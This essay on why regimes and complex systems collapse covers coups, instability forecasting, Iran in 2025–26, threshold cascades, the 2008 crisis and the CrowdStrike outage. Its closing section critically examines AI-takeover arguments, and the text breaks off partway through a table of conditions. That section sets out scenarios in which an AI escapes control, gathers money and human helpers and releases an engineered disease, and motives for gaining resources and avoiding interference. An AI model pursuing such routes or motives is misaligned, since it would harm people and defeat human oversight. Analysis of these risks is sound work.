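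The statistics support Singh less firmly than the interviews do. They show that coups succeed more often when senior officers lead them and after earlier successes. Sutton (2016) points out in *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, that these are only two correlations and that generals may succeed simply because they command more firepower. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters choose when to act and wait until their prospects justify the risk of execution. Their success rate would therefore be near one-half even if some governments were much more fragile than others, so it is weak evidence about fragility.

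Orbach accepts the coordination theory but thinks Singh underrates the role of ideology and civilians. In the plot against Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed German soldiers would not follow the conspirators while he lived, so the conspiracy failed once it was clear he had survived. In Tokyo in February 1936, senior generals were divided over a revolt by junior officers until the emperor ordered them to suppress it. In Turkey in 2016, rebels occupied a television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through a phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. These cases fit a broader version of Singh's theory, in which a ruler's prestige or a crowd in the street changes what officers expect of one another.

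In this account, loyalty can disappear suddenly, since each officer may be loyal only because he believes the others are. Neither the government nor an outside observer can easily tell this kind of loyalty from real commitment.

### What a four-variable forecast implies

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) reported that four variables were enough to classify about 80% of its cases correctly. Goldstone and several co-authors had expected that only a complicated model could predict instability, given its many possible influences, but more elaborate models, including neural networks, did not do substantially better.

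The study covered countries with more than half a million people from 1955 to 2003. It counted civil wars, the overthrow of democracies, revolutions, state collapse and mass killings by governments as instability. It matched each of 117 outbreaks with three countries in the same region that were stable at the time, and compared the countries as they were two years before the outbreak.

The variables were the type of government, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. Type of government mattered most. The odds of instability were about 37 times as high in a partial democracy with "factionalism" (polarised, winner-take-all politics) as in an otherwise similar full autocracy. James Vreeland, another political scientist, had objected that the coding of factionalism already includes low-level violence, so the model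 might be using violence to predict violence. When Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of unrest, the effect of government type did not change significantly. They think the variable captures relations among elites.

To test the model on new cases, the researchers used it to forecast each year from 1995 to 2004 with only the data an analyst would have had beforehand. Of 21 outbreaks, 18 occurred in countries that the model had placed in the riskiest fifth, but that fifth also contained 233 cases in which a country stayed stable that year. A country in the riskiest fifth therefore had about a 7% chance of an outbreak in a given year, compared with 0.3% for the rest. The model is good at identifying vulnerable countries but is little help in predicting when a trigger will come.

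A single predictor can reflect many causes. Infant mortality, for example, is a convenient measure of poverty, poor administration and much else, though infant deaths do not directly bring down governments. The forecast gives little support to single-driver models, because even in the riskiest group no outbreak followed about 93% of the time. It gives no more support to a model that requires all the factors together, since none of the four risk factors was necessary for an outbreak.

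In the model, each factor multiplies the odds of an outbreak, so two factors together can raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. If a full autocracy with low infant mortality had a 0.1% chance of an outbreak, high infant mortality alone would raise this to about 0.7%, and a change to a factional partial democracy alone would raise it to about 3.6%. With both, the chance would be nearly 20%. The multiplication is partly an assumption of the statistical method, but the model's accuracy suggests it is reasonable.

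The model also forecasts instability, which a government may survive. Its list of outbreaks includes Iran in 2004, when the Islamic Republic became less democratic but did not fall. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that the model's accuracy peaked in the decade that Goldstone and colleagues had used to test it, and was relatively poor afterwards. They also found that the Arab uprisings alone did not account for the decline, and concluded that the drivers of instability change over time. Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021) nonetheless defended simple models in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, proposing two that use only type of government, infant mortality and the number of years since the last outbreak.

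### Iran, 2025–26

On 28 December 2025, shopkeepers in Tehran closed their shops to protest the collapse of Iran's currency. The protests spread across the country, and many demonstrators began to demand an end to the Islamic Republic. In *The Atlantic* in January, Goldstone and the Iran analyst Karim Sadjadpour judged that Iran met nearly all of Goldstone's five conditions for the first time since the 1979 revolution. They wrote that the most important thing still missing was a decision by the security forces to stop killing for the government.

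Iran's forces made no such decision. The government cut off the internet on 8 January, and its forces killed thousands of people that month, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader*.

Within weeks, on 28 February, US and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, supreme leader since 1989, and a number of senior officials and commanders. ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* (2026) reports that the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that selects the leader, chose his son Mojtaba on 8 March. In June, President Masoud Pezeshkian displayed a memorandum to end the war with the United States, but in November the two sides were still negotiating and President Trump was still threatening to resume full-scale war.

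The economy shrank by 10% in the second quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and unemployment rose by half a million. An American blockade cut oil exports to about 260,000 barrels a day in September, roughly a sixth of the pre-war level. Hindustan Times nevertheless says the government has kept the country running and may expect to last a long time.

By early December 2026, Mojtaba Khamenei had still not appeared in public, though he was issuing written messages. According to the Hindustan Times, six men from the Supreme National Security Council dominate decisions. They include Pezeshkian, council secretary Mohsen Rezaei and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's principal military force. Hossein Taeb, who heads the Basij, a paramilitary force that recruits through mosques, largely controls internal security. Since the war began, his followers have held nightly rallies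 in the squares that protesters might otherwise fill, and have handed out rifles to loyalists. He has also overseen nearly 700 executions this year.

Analysts generally attribute the government's survival to the unity of this security apparatus. Vahid Pourostad (2026), in *Why Has the Islamic Republic Not Yet Fallen?*, an article in Persian for Radio Farda, argues that discontent has repeatedly exceeded the government's ability to persuade people, but has never coincided with a split within the ruling elite or a breakdown of the forces of repression. Mina (2026), in *Survival Is Not Strength*, agrees that the state proved resilient but warns that it depends increasingly on coercion. Other authoritarian governments have looked stable for years before a sudden crisis.

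After Iran's ruler was killed, clerics and commanders replaced him in eight days, and a decentralized chain of command let the armed forces keep fighting. This is strong evidence against one single-driver model, in which killing the ruler is enough to bring down the state.

The case is less useful for choosing among the other models. The shocks arrived one after another. The crowds were largest in January, when Khamenei was alive and his commanders were in place. By the time he died, the crowds had gone, and the war strengthened patriotic feeling. The worst economic figures came later still. Someone who thinks that revolution requires several conditions at once can therefore explain why it did not happen, but so can someone who follows Chorley and looks only at the soldiers. Elites and soldiers both stayed with the government, so the case is not evidence of which mattered more.

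The evidence of elite unity is also weaker than the confident explanations suggest. Digi24's *Cine conduce cu adevărat Iranul?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Reinhard Schulze, a scholar of Islam, who also counts six powerful men but includes Taeb and the head of the judiciary and leaves out the president and the foreign minister. He describes the six as a power cartel whose members cooperate but may have different interests. Azizi (2026), in *Tehran Games*, sees Mojtaba Khamenei consolidating power and hardliners close to him gaining influence. Outsiders can't be sure how united the rulers are if they disagree about who rules. Inferring the rulers' unity from the government's survival would be circular, as it was for the Ottomans.

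### Three governments that fell

Syria, Bangladesh and Nepal all lost their governments within about a year of one another, in very different ways.

| Country and result | Scope | Speed | Elite cohesion | Security-force loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran: survived, as of early December 2026 | Nationwide protests in January 2026, little open unrest since the war | Protests grew for about two weeks before the massacres | No open split, but outsiders disagree about who rules | Forces obeyed orders to kill |
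| Syria: fell on 8 December 2024 | Armed offensive from the north-west, which other rebels joined | 11 days from first attack to fall of the capital | No open split before President Assad fled | Many units gave up or went home |
| Bangladesh: fell on 5 August 2024 | Student protests that became a nationwide movement | About five weeks | Ruling party held together, but army leaders deserted the prime minister | Police fired on crowds, but the army refused to enforce a final curfew by force |
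| Nepal: fell on 9 September 2025 | Youth protests in Kathmandu and other cities | Two days | Ministers resigned and the coalition broke up | Police killed 19 people on the first day, but the army did not fight to save the government |

The clearest difference between Iran's government, which survived, and the three that fell is that only Iran's could still use its army to defend itself. Speed does not distinguish Iran from the others, since its protests built up more slowly than Nepal's and faster than Bangladesh's. Neither does scope, since Iran's protests were as widespread as any. Only in Nepal did the political elite visibly split before the government fell.

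This pattern fits Chorley's rule, but four cases are weak support for it, especially since three were chosen because the government fell. The government of Belarus also survived huge protests in 2020, and its forces stayed loyal. None of these governments fell while its army was still fighting hard for it, which would be a convincing exception to the rule.

Syria also shows how much soldiers' loyalty can depend on events abroad. Assad had survived years of civil war with help from Russia and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. By late 2024 Russia was absorbed in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, so Assad's poorly paid conscripts had less reason to expect rescue. Goldstone's international condition therefore worked by changing what the soldiers expected.

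These falls also differed in how much of the regime they removed. Syria lost its army and ruling party along with its president. In Bangladesh and Nepal, interim governments took office within days and the army remained intact. Neither country collapsed in the sense archaeologists use.

### Is disloyalty a cause or only the last sign?

If officers desert whichever side they expect to lose, their desertion may come too late to explain much of the outcome. Similarly, a company that is about to fail stops paying its staff, but the missed payday isn't why it fails. On this view, scope, speed and elite divisions decide the outcome, and soldiers side with whoever they expect to win.

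The order of events partly shows whether soldiers' refusal to fight causes a government's fall or responds to it. Reuters reported that Bangladesh's generals decided on the evening of 4 August that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister, fled to India the next day. She still controlled the government when the generals decided, so their refusal was not a response to her departure, though it followed weeks of killings that had spread the protests. In Syria, the first units abandoned Aleppo while Assad still held most of the country's large cities. Soldiers near Damascus gave up after seeing Aleppo, Hama and Homs fall. The early desertions helped bring Assad down, while many of the later ones were a response to a defeat that already looked certain. Nepal is closer to the later desertions in Syria, because its government disintegrated before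 anyone had really tested the army.

Security forces facing similar unrest can differ in loyalty. Bangladesh and Iran both had nationwide protests and leaders who were willing to kill large numbers of people. But Iran had the Revolutionary Guards, with their own business interests, and the Basij, whose members join through mosques. Bangladesh relied in the end on a regular army that earns money and prestige from United Nations peacekeeping, and a massacre could have put both at risk. Because these differences existed long before the protests, they are a good reason to treat loyalty as a separate vulnerability, even though the course of a crisis also affects it.

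The statistics also offer weak evidence that protesters' conduct does not determine what soldiers do. Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent methods to produce more defections, but found no statistically significant effect. Levine's figure for larger campaigns suggests that a campaign's scope still has some influence.

Loyalty therefore depends partly on the other three conditions, and a conjunctive model that treats it as fully independent would count some causes twice. Leaving it out would be worse, because a government can influence loyalty directly. Stephen reports in *How Mojtaba Khamenei reshuffled his hardline team for long war* that in August 2026 Iran gave key posts to veteran commanders as it prepared for conflict abroad and unrest at home.

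## How can a small shock bring down a large system?

A radio broadcast can turn an army against its government if officers are already waiting to see which side the others will join. Observers can't see that the officers are waiting, so they may credit the broadcast with the whole result. People can easily make the same mistake about crowds, lakes, power grids and banks, where existing conditions can allow a minor event to do enormous damage.

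### One rioter's threshold

The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the classic explanation for crowds in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or share of the group that must already be rioting before he or she joins. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Granovetter uses the term "instigators" for people with a threshold of zero, who will riot alone. More cautious people may wait until 80% or 90% of the group has joined.

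Suppose 100 people stand in a square, and each has a threshold, which is the number of rioters they must see before they join in. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 now sees one rioter and joins in. That makes two rioters, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody follows because nobody has a threshold of 1 any more. The average willingness to riot is almost the same in both crowds. But a newspaper would report a mass riot in one town and a lone vandal in the other, and its readers would probably conclude that people in the first town were much angrier.

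In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state the general rule that a cascade reaches everyone only if, at every level of participation *L* below the full group, more than *L* people have thresholds of *L* or less. In the altered crowd this fails at *L* = 1, because only the instigator has a threshold of 1 or less. A crowd of 100 people who all have a threshold of 1 is far more willing to riot than either of the other two crowds, but no one riots because there is no instigator.

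Granovetter's crowd is so sensitive partly because he assumed that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko simulated people who sometimes join too early, hold back or go home, with an average error rate of about 3%. They gave groups of 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and chose a spread that Granovetter had identified as critical. Without errors, about a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. With errors, participation rose to 100% within about 25 rounds, because a few people joined early by mistake and raised the number of participants enough to meet other people's thresholds. Errors also started cascades in some groups that had too few instigators, and they never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded.

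The size of this effect depends on the distribution of thresholds. When Macy and Evtushenko spread the thresholds evenly, as in Granovetter's riot, errors made the outcome only modestly more predictable. But in a large crowd where most people need little encouragement, one person's absence matters much less than Granovetter's example suggests, because someone else will probably set the crowd off. The distribution of thresholds, which is the vulnerability, therefore matters more than who triggers the riot.

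### Hidden preferences in 1989

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) explains that governments can't see these thresholds because people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification, and told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that people dislike doing it, some more than others. It makes the government look stronger than it is, even to those who hate it. A slight rise in visible opposition can then draw in people who didn't want to oppose the government alone, and they draw in others.

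Kuran later applied the argument to the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe, which surprised rulers, dissidents and foreign observers. In the East German city of Leipzig, a few thousand people joined the weekly demonstrations in late September. About 70,000 marched on 9 October, when the security forces held back, and more than 100,000 marched a week later. On 9 November the government opened the Berlin Wall. On Kuran's account, many East Germans had disliked the system for years before the marches, and each larger march made it safer to show their dislike. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had also given them reason to think that Soviet troops would stay in their barracks, which lowered people's thresholds for protesting across the region.

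The argument is plausible but difficult to test, since people who conceal their opinions from the police also conceal them from researchers. Asking them after a revolution does not solve the problem, because almost everyone then has a reason to claim that they always opposed the old government. If an expected uprising never comes, a defender of the theory can say that some threshold was a little too high. The theory predicts that revolutions will keep surprising well-informed people, as those of 1989 did, but any theory in which outsiders lack good information would predict the same.

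### Tipping points

Some systems with no people in them also have thresholds. A shallow lake can be clear, with plants on the bottom that hold the mud in place, or murky, with too little light for plants to grow. Each condition sustains itself. Fertiliser that washes in from farms favours the murky one. A simple equation with these properties is:

d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³ − *h*

Here *x* is the state of the lake, positive when it is clear and negative when it is murky, and *h* is the stress from fertiliser. The left-hand side is the rate at which *x* changes. The lake is in balance when that rate is zero, and with no stress this happens at *x* = 1, 0 and −1. The clear state at 1 and the murky state at −1 are stable, meaning the lake returns to them after a small disturbance. The balance at 0 is the tipping threshold, and it is unstable, like that of a ball on the ridge between two valleys.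 A disturbance that pushes a clear lake below 0 will leave it murky.

As the stress rises, the clear state and the tipping threshold move towards each other.

| Stress *h* | Clear state | Tipping threshold | Push needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 0.39 | none | none | none |

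Between the first row and the fourth, the lake loses about a third of its clarity and nearly nine-tenths of its margin of safety. Someone who measured only clarity would badly underestimate the danger. At a stress of about 0.385, the clear state and the threshold meet and disappear, and the lake turns murky without any push.

Suppose a storm stirs up the mud and lowers *x* by 0.2. An unstressed lake recovers, but at a stress of 0.38 the same storm pushes the lake past its threshold, and *x* settles at about −1.15. The lake stays murky after the storm passes, and would stay murky even if the farmers stopped using fertiliser altogether, because the murky state is also stable at zero stress. Restoring clear water would take an active measure, such as replanting the bottom.

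*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a similar route to an AI catastrophe, in which smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock causes it to collapse. However, nobody has an equation like this for a whole society, and a society can decline without having a tipping point.

### What early-warning signals can detect

A system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the lake equation, recovery takes about ten times as long at a stress of 0.38 as at zero. Because the effects of one disturbance have not faded when the next arrives, measurements swing more widely and each resembles the previous one more closely. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed these warning signs in *Nature* in 2009.

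Researchers can use the signs to detect that a system is losing resilience if they have long records with frequent measurements and the stress builds slowly compared with the system's recovery. They cannot use them to predict the date when the system will tip, because that depends partly on when the next shock arrives. They also cannot use them to foresee a shock so large that it tips a system still far from its threshold. The signs can also be false alarms, since a run of worse storms will make a lake's clarity swing more widely even if the lake is as resilient as ever.

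Some vulnerable systems show no such signs. In Granovetter's altered crowd, one person riots while the other 99 stand still. An observer could not tell from their behaviour that one newcomer with a threshold of 1 would lead everyone else to riot.

### Two networks that need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled what happens when two networks depend on each other in this way. The networks have the same number of nodes. In the simplest version, the links within each are random, every power station depends on one computer, and that computer depends on the same power station. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network. A cascade proceeds as follows:

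1. Some power stations fail at random, and the computers that depend on them stop.
2. These losses cut other power stations off from the main part of the grid. They stop too, and so do their computers.
3. The loss of those computers cuts further computers off from the main computer network, and their power stations stop.
4. The grid breaks up further, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

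Let *p* be the fraction of nodes that survive the first failure, *k* the average number of links that a node has within its own network, and *P* the fraction of nodes still working at the end. For a single random network:

*P* = *p* × (1 − exp(−*kP*))

The term exp(−*kP*) is the chance that none of a node's links leads to the working cluster, so the bracket is the chance that at least one does. In the coupled pair, a node needs such a link in both networks. If both have the same average number of links, the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues reduce to the same formula with the bracket squared:

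*P* = *p* × (1 − exp(−*kP*))²

The square makes a great difference. With an average of four links per node, the two formulas give these results:

| Nodes that fail at first | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

A single network shrinks gradually and disappears only when *p* falls below 1/*k*, which here means that 75% of its nodes have failed. The coupled pair fails when *p* falls below about 2.455/*k*, or after a loss of about 39%. As *p* crosses that point, the share of nodes still working drops from 31% to practically zero. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) also contrasts the continuous breakdown of isolated networks with the abrupt collapse of interdependent ones.

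A loss of 39% is not a small shock. A small shock is enough only if the pair of networks is already near its threshold, either because it has lost many nodes or because it had few links to begin with. The collapse is then again a build-up followed by a trigger. With an average of 2.5 links per node, for example, losing just under 2% of the nodes at first destroys the whole system.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that coupled networks with a few large hubs and many sparsely linked nodes are more fragile than coupled networks with the same average number of links shared evenly. Hubs help a single network survive random failures, but a hub in a coupled pair may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, and it stops working when that node does.

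Real infrastructure withstands failures better than the model does because it has repair crews, backup batteries and manual controls. Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin later found that the breakdown becomes gradual again if few enough nodes depend on the other network. The figure of 2.455 therefore applies to an idealised pair of networks and can't be applied exactly to any actual grid.

### The financial crisis of 2008

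Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2010 that it was "essential to distinguish between triggers" and vulnerabilities. The best-known trigger was losses on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. His 2012 speech *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response* cites data from the time that put all outstanding subprime loans in 2007 at well under $1 trillion and the potential losses at hundreds of billions. World stock markets sometimes lose more than that in a day without obvious harm. The financial crisis that followed the subprime losses was the worst since the 1930s, and US unemployment reached 10% in October 2009.

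Bernanke gives two reasons to doubt that the real trigger was the whole housing bust, which wiped out nearly $7 trillion of paper wealth. First, much of the fall in house prices came after September 2008, when it was more a result of the crisis than a cause. Second, the fall in internet company shares a few years earlier had destroyed more than $8 trillion, but led only to a short, mild recession without major financial instability.

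He attributes the difference mainly to who bore the losses. Many kinds of investors shared the losses on internet shares, but mortgage losses fell heavily on banks and other firms that had borrowed most of what they invested. A saver whose shares fall by 5% is a little poorer, whereas the same fall makes a bank with $100 of assets and $96 of debt insolvent.

Many of these firms also had to renew their loans, often every day. In the repo market, they borrowed cash against securities, and the lender kept a safety margin called a haircut. If a firm holds $100 billion of securities and its lenders require a 2% haircut, they lend it $98 billion. If they become nervous and raise the haircut to 10%, they will lend only $90 billion, and the firm must immediately find another $8 billion or sell securities. When many firms sell at once, prices fall, which makes lenders even more nervous.

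Lenders in this position resemble Granovetter's rioters. Bernanke points out that a panic can start merely because lenders worry that other lenders may lose confidence. He thinks such runs help explain why the crisis worsened so suddenly and why standard market indicators largely failed to forecast it. Central banks tried to stop the runs by lending to firms that nobody else would fund.

Bernanke had a reason to favour an account in which hidden weaknesses magnified a modest shock, because it makes the Federal Reserve's failure to foresee the crisis easier to excuse, though he also criticised its supervision of banks. His comparison with the internet bust is good evidence whatever his motives, because the two involved similar losses of wealth but had very different results. However, it is only one comparison, and it can't show which of the vulnerabilities he lists were necessary for the crisis.

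### The faulty update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, an update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals, financial companies and government offices. Business Standard's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026) cites the outage as an example of how heavily the world depends on a few providers.

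The error was small. A new type of update had 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a "confluence" of this mismatch and two other flaws. The program had no check to stop it from reading past the end of its list, and no test had required a specific value in the 21st field. The mismatch had existed since February without doing harm, because earlier updates accepted anything in that field. The July update was the first to require a specific value there, so the program tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. Releasing the update in stages would have limited the number of computers it reached, but CrowdStrike did not do this.

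CrowdStrike's faulty file was available for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of these devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the outage hit every airline among the 500 largest US companies by revenue, and about three-quarters of the top health organisations and banks. *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500*, by the insurance analytics firm Parametrix, estimates that these 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, had $5.4 billion in direct losses. The estimate doesn't cover indirect losses or smaller companies.

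The CrowdStrike outage did not become a collapse, mainly because the crashed computers did not crash others. The same faulty file crashed all 8.5 million machines, and the number stopped growing once CrowdStrike withdrew it. The outage had some knock-on effects, such as Delta Air Lines cancelling about 7,000 flights over five days as it struggled to match crews with aircraft. But these effects faded as the machines came back, and did not spread between industries as the bank runs of 2008 had spread between markets.

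Technicians also still had what they needed to make repairs. Electricity, telephones and more than 99% of Windows machines still worked, so they could look up Microsoft's instructions and remove the faulty file, and nobody was trying to stop them. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) notes that customers restored many systems within hours. ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses* reports that more than 97% of the affected software was back online by 24 July. By 29 July the figure was about 99%, which is close to normal because the count usually varies by about 1% from week to week.

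Most victims could also afford the damage. According to Claims Journal (2024), the six airlines among the 500 companies lost about $860 million, less than 0.5% of their combined revenue. Jonatan Hatzor, who runs Parametrix, said the outage showed the "boundaries" of such an event as well as its possible extent. A future outage could exceed those boundaries. Parametrix found that industries relying on physical computers took longer to recover. The outage would have been more like the coupled networks of Buldyrev and colleagues if the repair tools had run on the affected machines, or if the update had also stopped power stations.

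### How much the size of a trigger matters

When failures cascade, the size of the trigger is a poor predictor of the size of the outcome. The sudden failure of 8.5 million computers was mostly resolved within ten days, while losses on a fairly small class of mortgages led to years of unemployment. A ruined palace is therefore not proof that a large shock destroyed it.

A drought may destroy a kingdom near its tipping point even if it is milder than several the kingdom survived a century earlier. This also weakens the reply that the kingdom survived those earlier droughts only because they were too small.

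## Could one jump in AI capability be enough for a takeover?

In the financial crisis and the CrowdStrike outage, the trigger and the vulnerability had separate origins. Under the single-driver argument for AI takeover, a capable enough system would itself create the vulnerabilities it needs.

### How intelligence could supply the rest

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

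The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the idea into a simple equation in *Superintelligence* (2014):

d*I*/d*t* = *O* ÷ *R*

*I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the effort and skill that go into improving it, and *R* is how hard it is to improve. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, *O* grows with *I*. If *R* stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If each improvement also makes the next one easier, intelligence grows even faster until it reaches a physical limit. If improvements get harder quickly enough, growth slows.

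Bostrom cares about the speed of takeoff because it affects whether rivals can keep up. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead. Its rivals would stay close behind throughout a five-year takeoff, but if takeoff lasted a week, the leader would finish before any of them started. The leader may then have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, technological and other advantages great enough to achieve complete world domination.

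The crucial step is from intelligence to power. Bostrom lists six "superpowers": improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He argues that a system with the first could use it to acquire the other five. Let *C* be capability, *M* money, *A* access to computers, *H* human helpers and *W* weapons. A multi-factor theorist thinks a takeover needs all five. On Bostrom's argument, there is some level *c* at which

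*C* ≥ *c* → *M* ∧ *A* ∧ *H* ∧ *W*

Capability is then the only independent item on the list, because it is a common cause of the other four. A system that began with nothing else could steal or earn money online, then use it to rent computers, hire people by email, and pay a laboratory to make something the system had designed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend the boldest version of this claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In their story, an AI called Sable escapes, gathers money and helpers, and eventually releases an engineered disease, but they don't claim events would follow that path. An amateur who plays a strong chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. On this view, objecting that an AI would have no access to weapons is like feeling safe against the program because you can't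 see how it could reach your king.

An AI system won't take over unless it tries to, so the argument requires a motive as well as capability. Bostrom thinks almost any goal would provide one, since more resources and less interference help with most goals. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers can't reliably choose an AI's goals with present training methods. They therefore assume a dangerous motive rather than counting it as a separate driver. For anyone who thinks training usually produces obedient systems, the motive is a second condition, and the model no longer has a single driver.

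Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reject the inference that advanced intelligence leads to extinction. For an AI acting on its own, they consider its autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence as well as its intelligence, along with the weakness of the safeguards around it. They want a separate argument for each step from the first failure to a permanent disaster. Bostrom could answer that a capable system would obtain access and persistence for itself, and that a safeguard's strength depends on what it has to stop.

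It is circular to say that a superintelligent AI could take over if "superintelligent" just means "able to defeat any safeguard", just as it is circular to say that a "large enough" drought would cause a society to collapse. The single-driver claim is informative only if it means that some level of ability, which developers could reach and could measure before a takeover, would defeat the safeguards that people could realistically build.

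### The conquest analogy

No one has observed an AI takeover, so some writers look for historical cases in which a small group defeated a much larger one. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three from the early sixteenth century.

| Conqueror | His own force | Local allies | Disease and division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Aztec empire, 1519–21 | About 500 men at first, 1,000 in the final assault | 80,000–200,000 warriors | Smallpox, and subject cities that resented Aztec rule |
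| Francisco Pizarro, Inca empire, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | Some Inca generals | An epidemic and a civil war |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean ports, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 European soldiers | Allies from local conflicts | Local conflicts, but no epidemic or civil war |

Kokotajlo argues that the invaders' technology was better, but not by enough to explain the results. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He suggests that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the invaders had gained from earlier conquests. They won even though they knew little about the places they attacked and fought one another along the way. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might need only a modest advantage over its opponents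 to take over, perhaps by advising one human faction that defeats the others.

One objection is that the conquerors had a great deal of help from local allies and disease. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that took the Aztec capital. Smallpox had killed the emperor Cuitláhuac the year before. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the Inca ruler whose death led to the civil war. In Africa, unfamiliar diseases killed the Europeans instead, and they held little territory beyond the coast until the nineteenth century.

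After readers raised the point about disease, Kokotajlo limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption". He later withdrew that limit after reading three long histories. His best reason is Afonso, who had no epidemic to help him and sometimes faced enemies with more cannon. But Afonso seized ports and did not have to subdue the empires behind them. Kokotajlo counts Afonso's plan as complete by 1513, but Afonso failed to take Aden that year, which left the Red Sea route to Egypt open.

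In defence of the two American cases, even if disease had killed nine-tenths of the Aztecs, the survivors would still have outnumbered the Spaniards by hundreds to one. But an epidemic also kills commanders and leaves fields untended, so a state can lose far more than nine-tenths of its ability to fight.

Kokotajlo understates the conquistadors' failures when he says they had few to set against these successes. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force that Cortés defeated, later led about 300 men inland in Florida, of whom four survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile held off the Spanish for centuries.

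In Mackie's terms, better technology and diplomacy were an insufficient but necessary part of a package that also included local allies and divided rulers. The conquests are therefore poor evidence for a single-driver model, but better evidence that the capability threshold may be low when the other conditions are easy to find. Resentful subjects and rival heirs are common in empires, and an AI today would find plenty of competing companies and hostile states. But it would start with a disadvantage that Cortés did not have, because it would run on computers that other people own and can switch off.

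### Would one crucial capability be enough?

An AI system might not need to be better than people at everything to take over. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Kaj Sotala argues that it needs only the capabilities that matter for a takeover, and he focuses on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. An AI that could break into almost any computer might be extremely dangerous even if it could not write a good novel or run a business.

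Sotala also sets a lower threshold for how much power such a system would need. He defines a "major strategic advantage" as one that lets an AI pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning ten million deaths or more. An AI with that advantage might have a reason to act even if it couldn't rule the world. If it expected a rival system to overtake it, acting now could give it a better chance of success than waiting, even if that chance was small.

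Skill in hacking, manipulation or biology might be enough for a takeover without the other two. But the surrounding conditions then matter more, because a specialist can't easily make up for a missing resource with some other talent. For example, how dangerous a given level of biological skill is depends on vaccines, disease monitoring and laboratory controls. Unusual intelligence isn't always necessary either. A head of state who can order a nuclear attack can kill millions because of their authority, which people could simply give to an AI.

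### Luuk's six conditions

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk of the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu tries to pinpoint where the single-driver argument could fail. Luuk divides a "fast" catastrophe, which takes minutes to a couple of weeks, into six conditions. A "slow" catastrophe takes months to years.

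| Condition | What it covers |
|---|---|
| T1 | A superintelligent system exists. |
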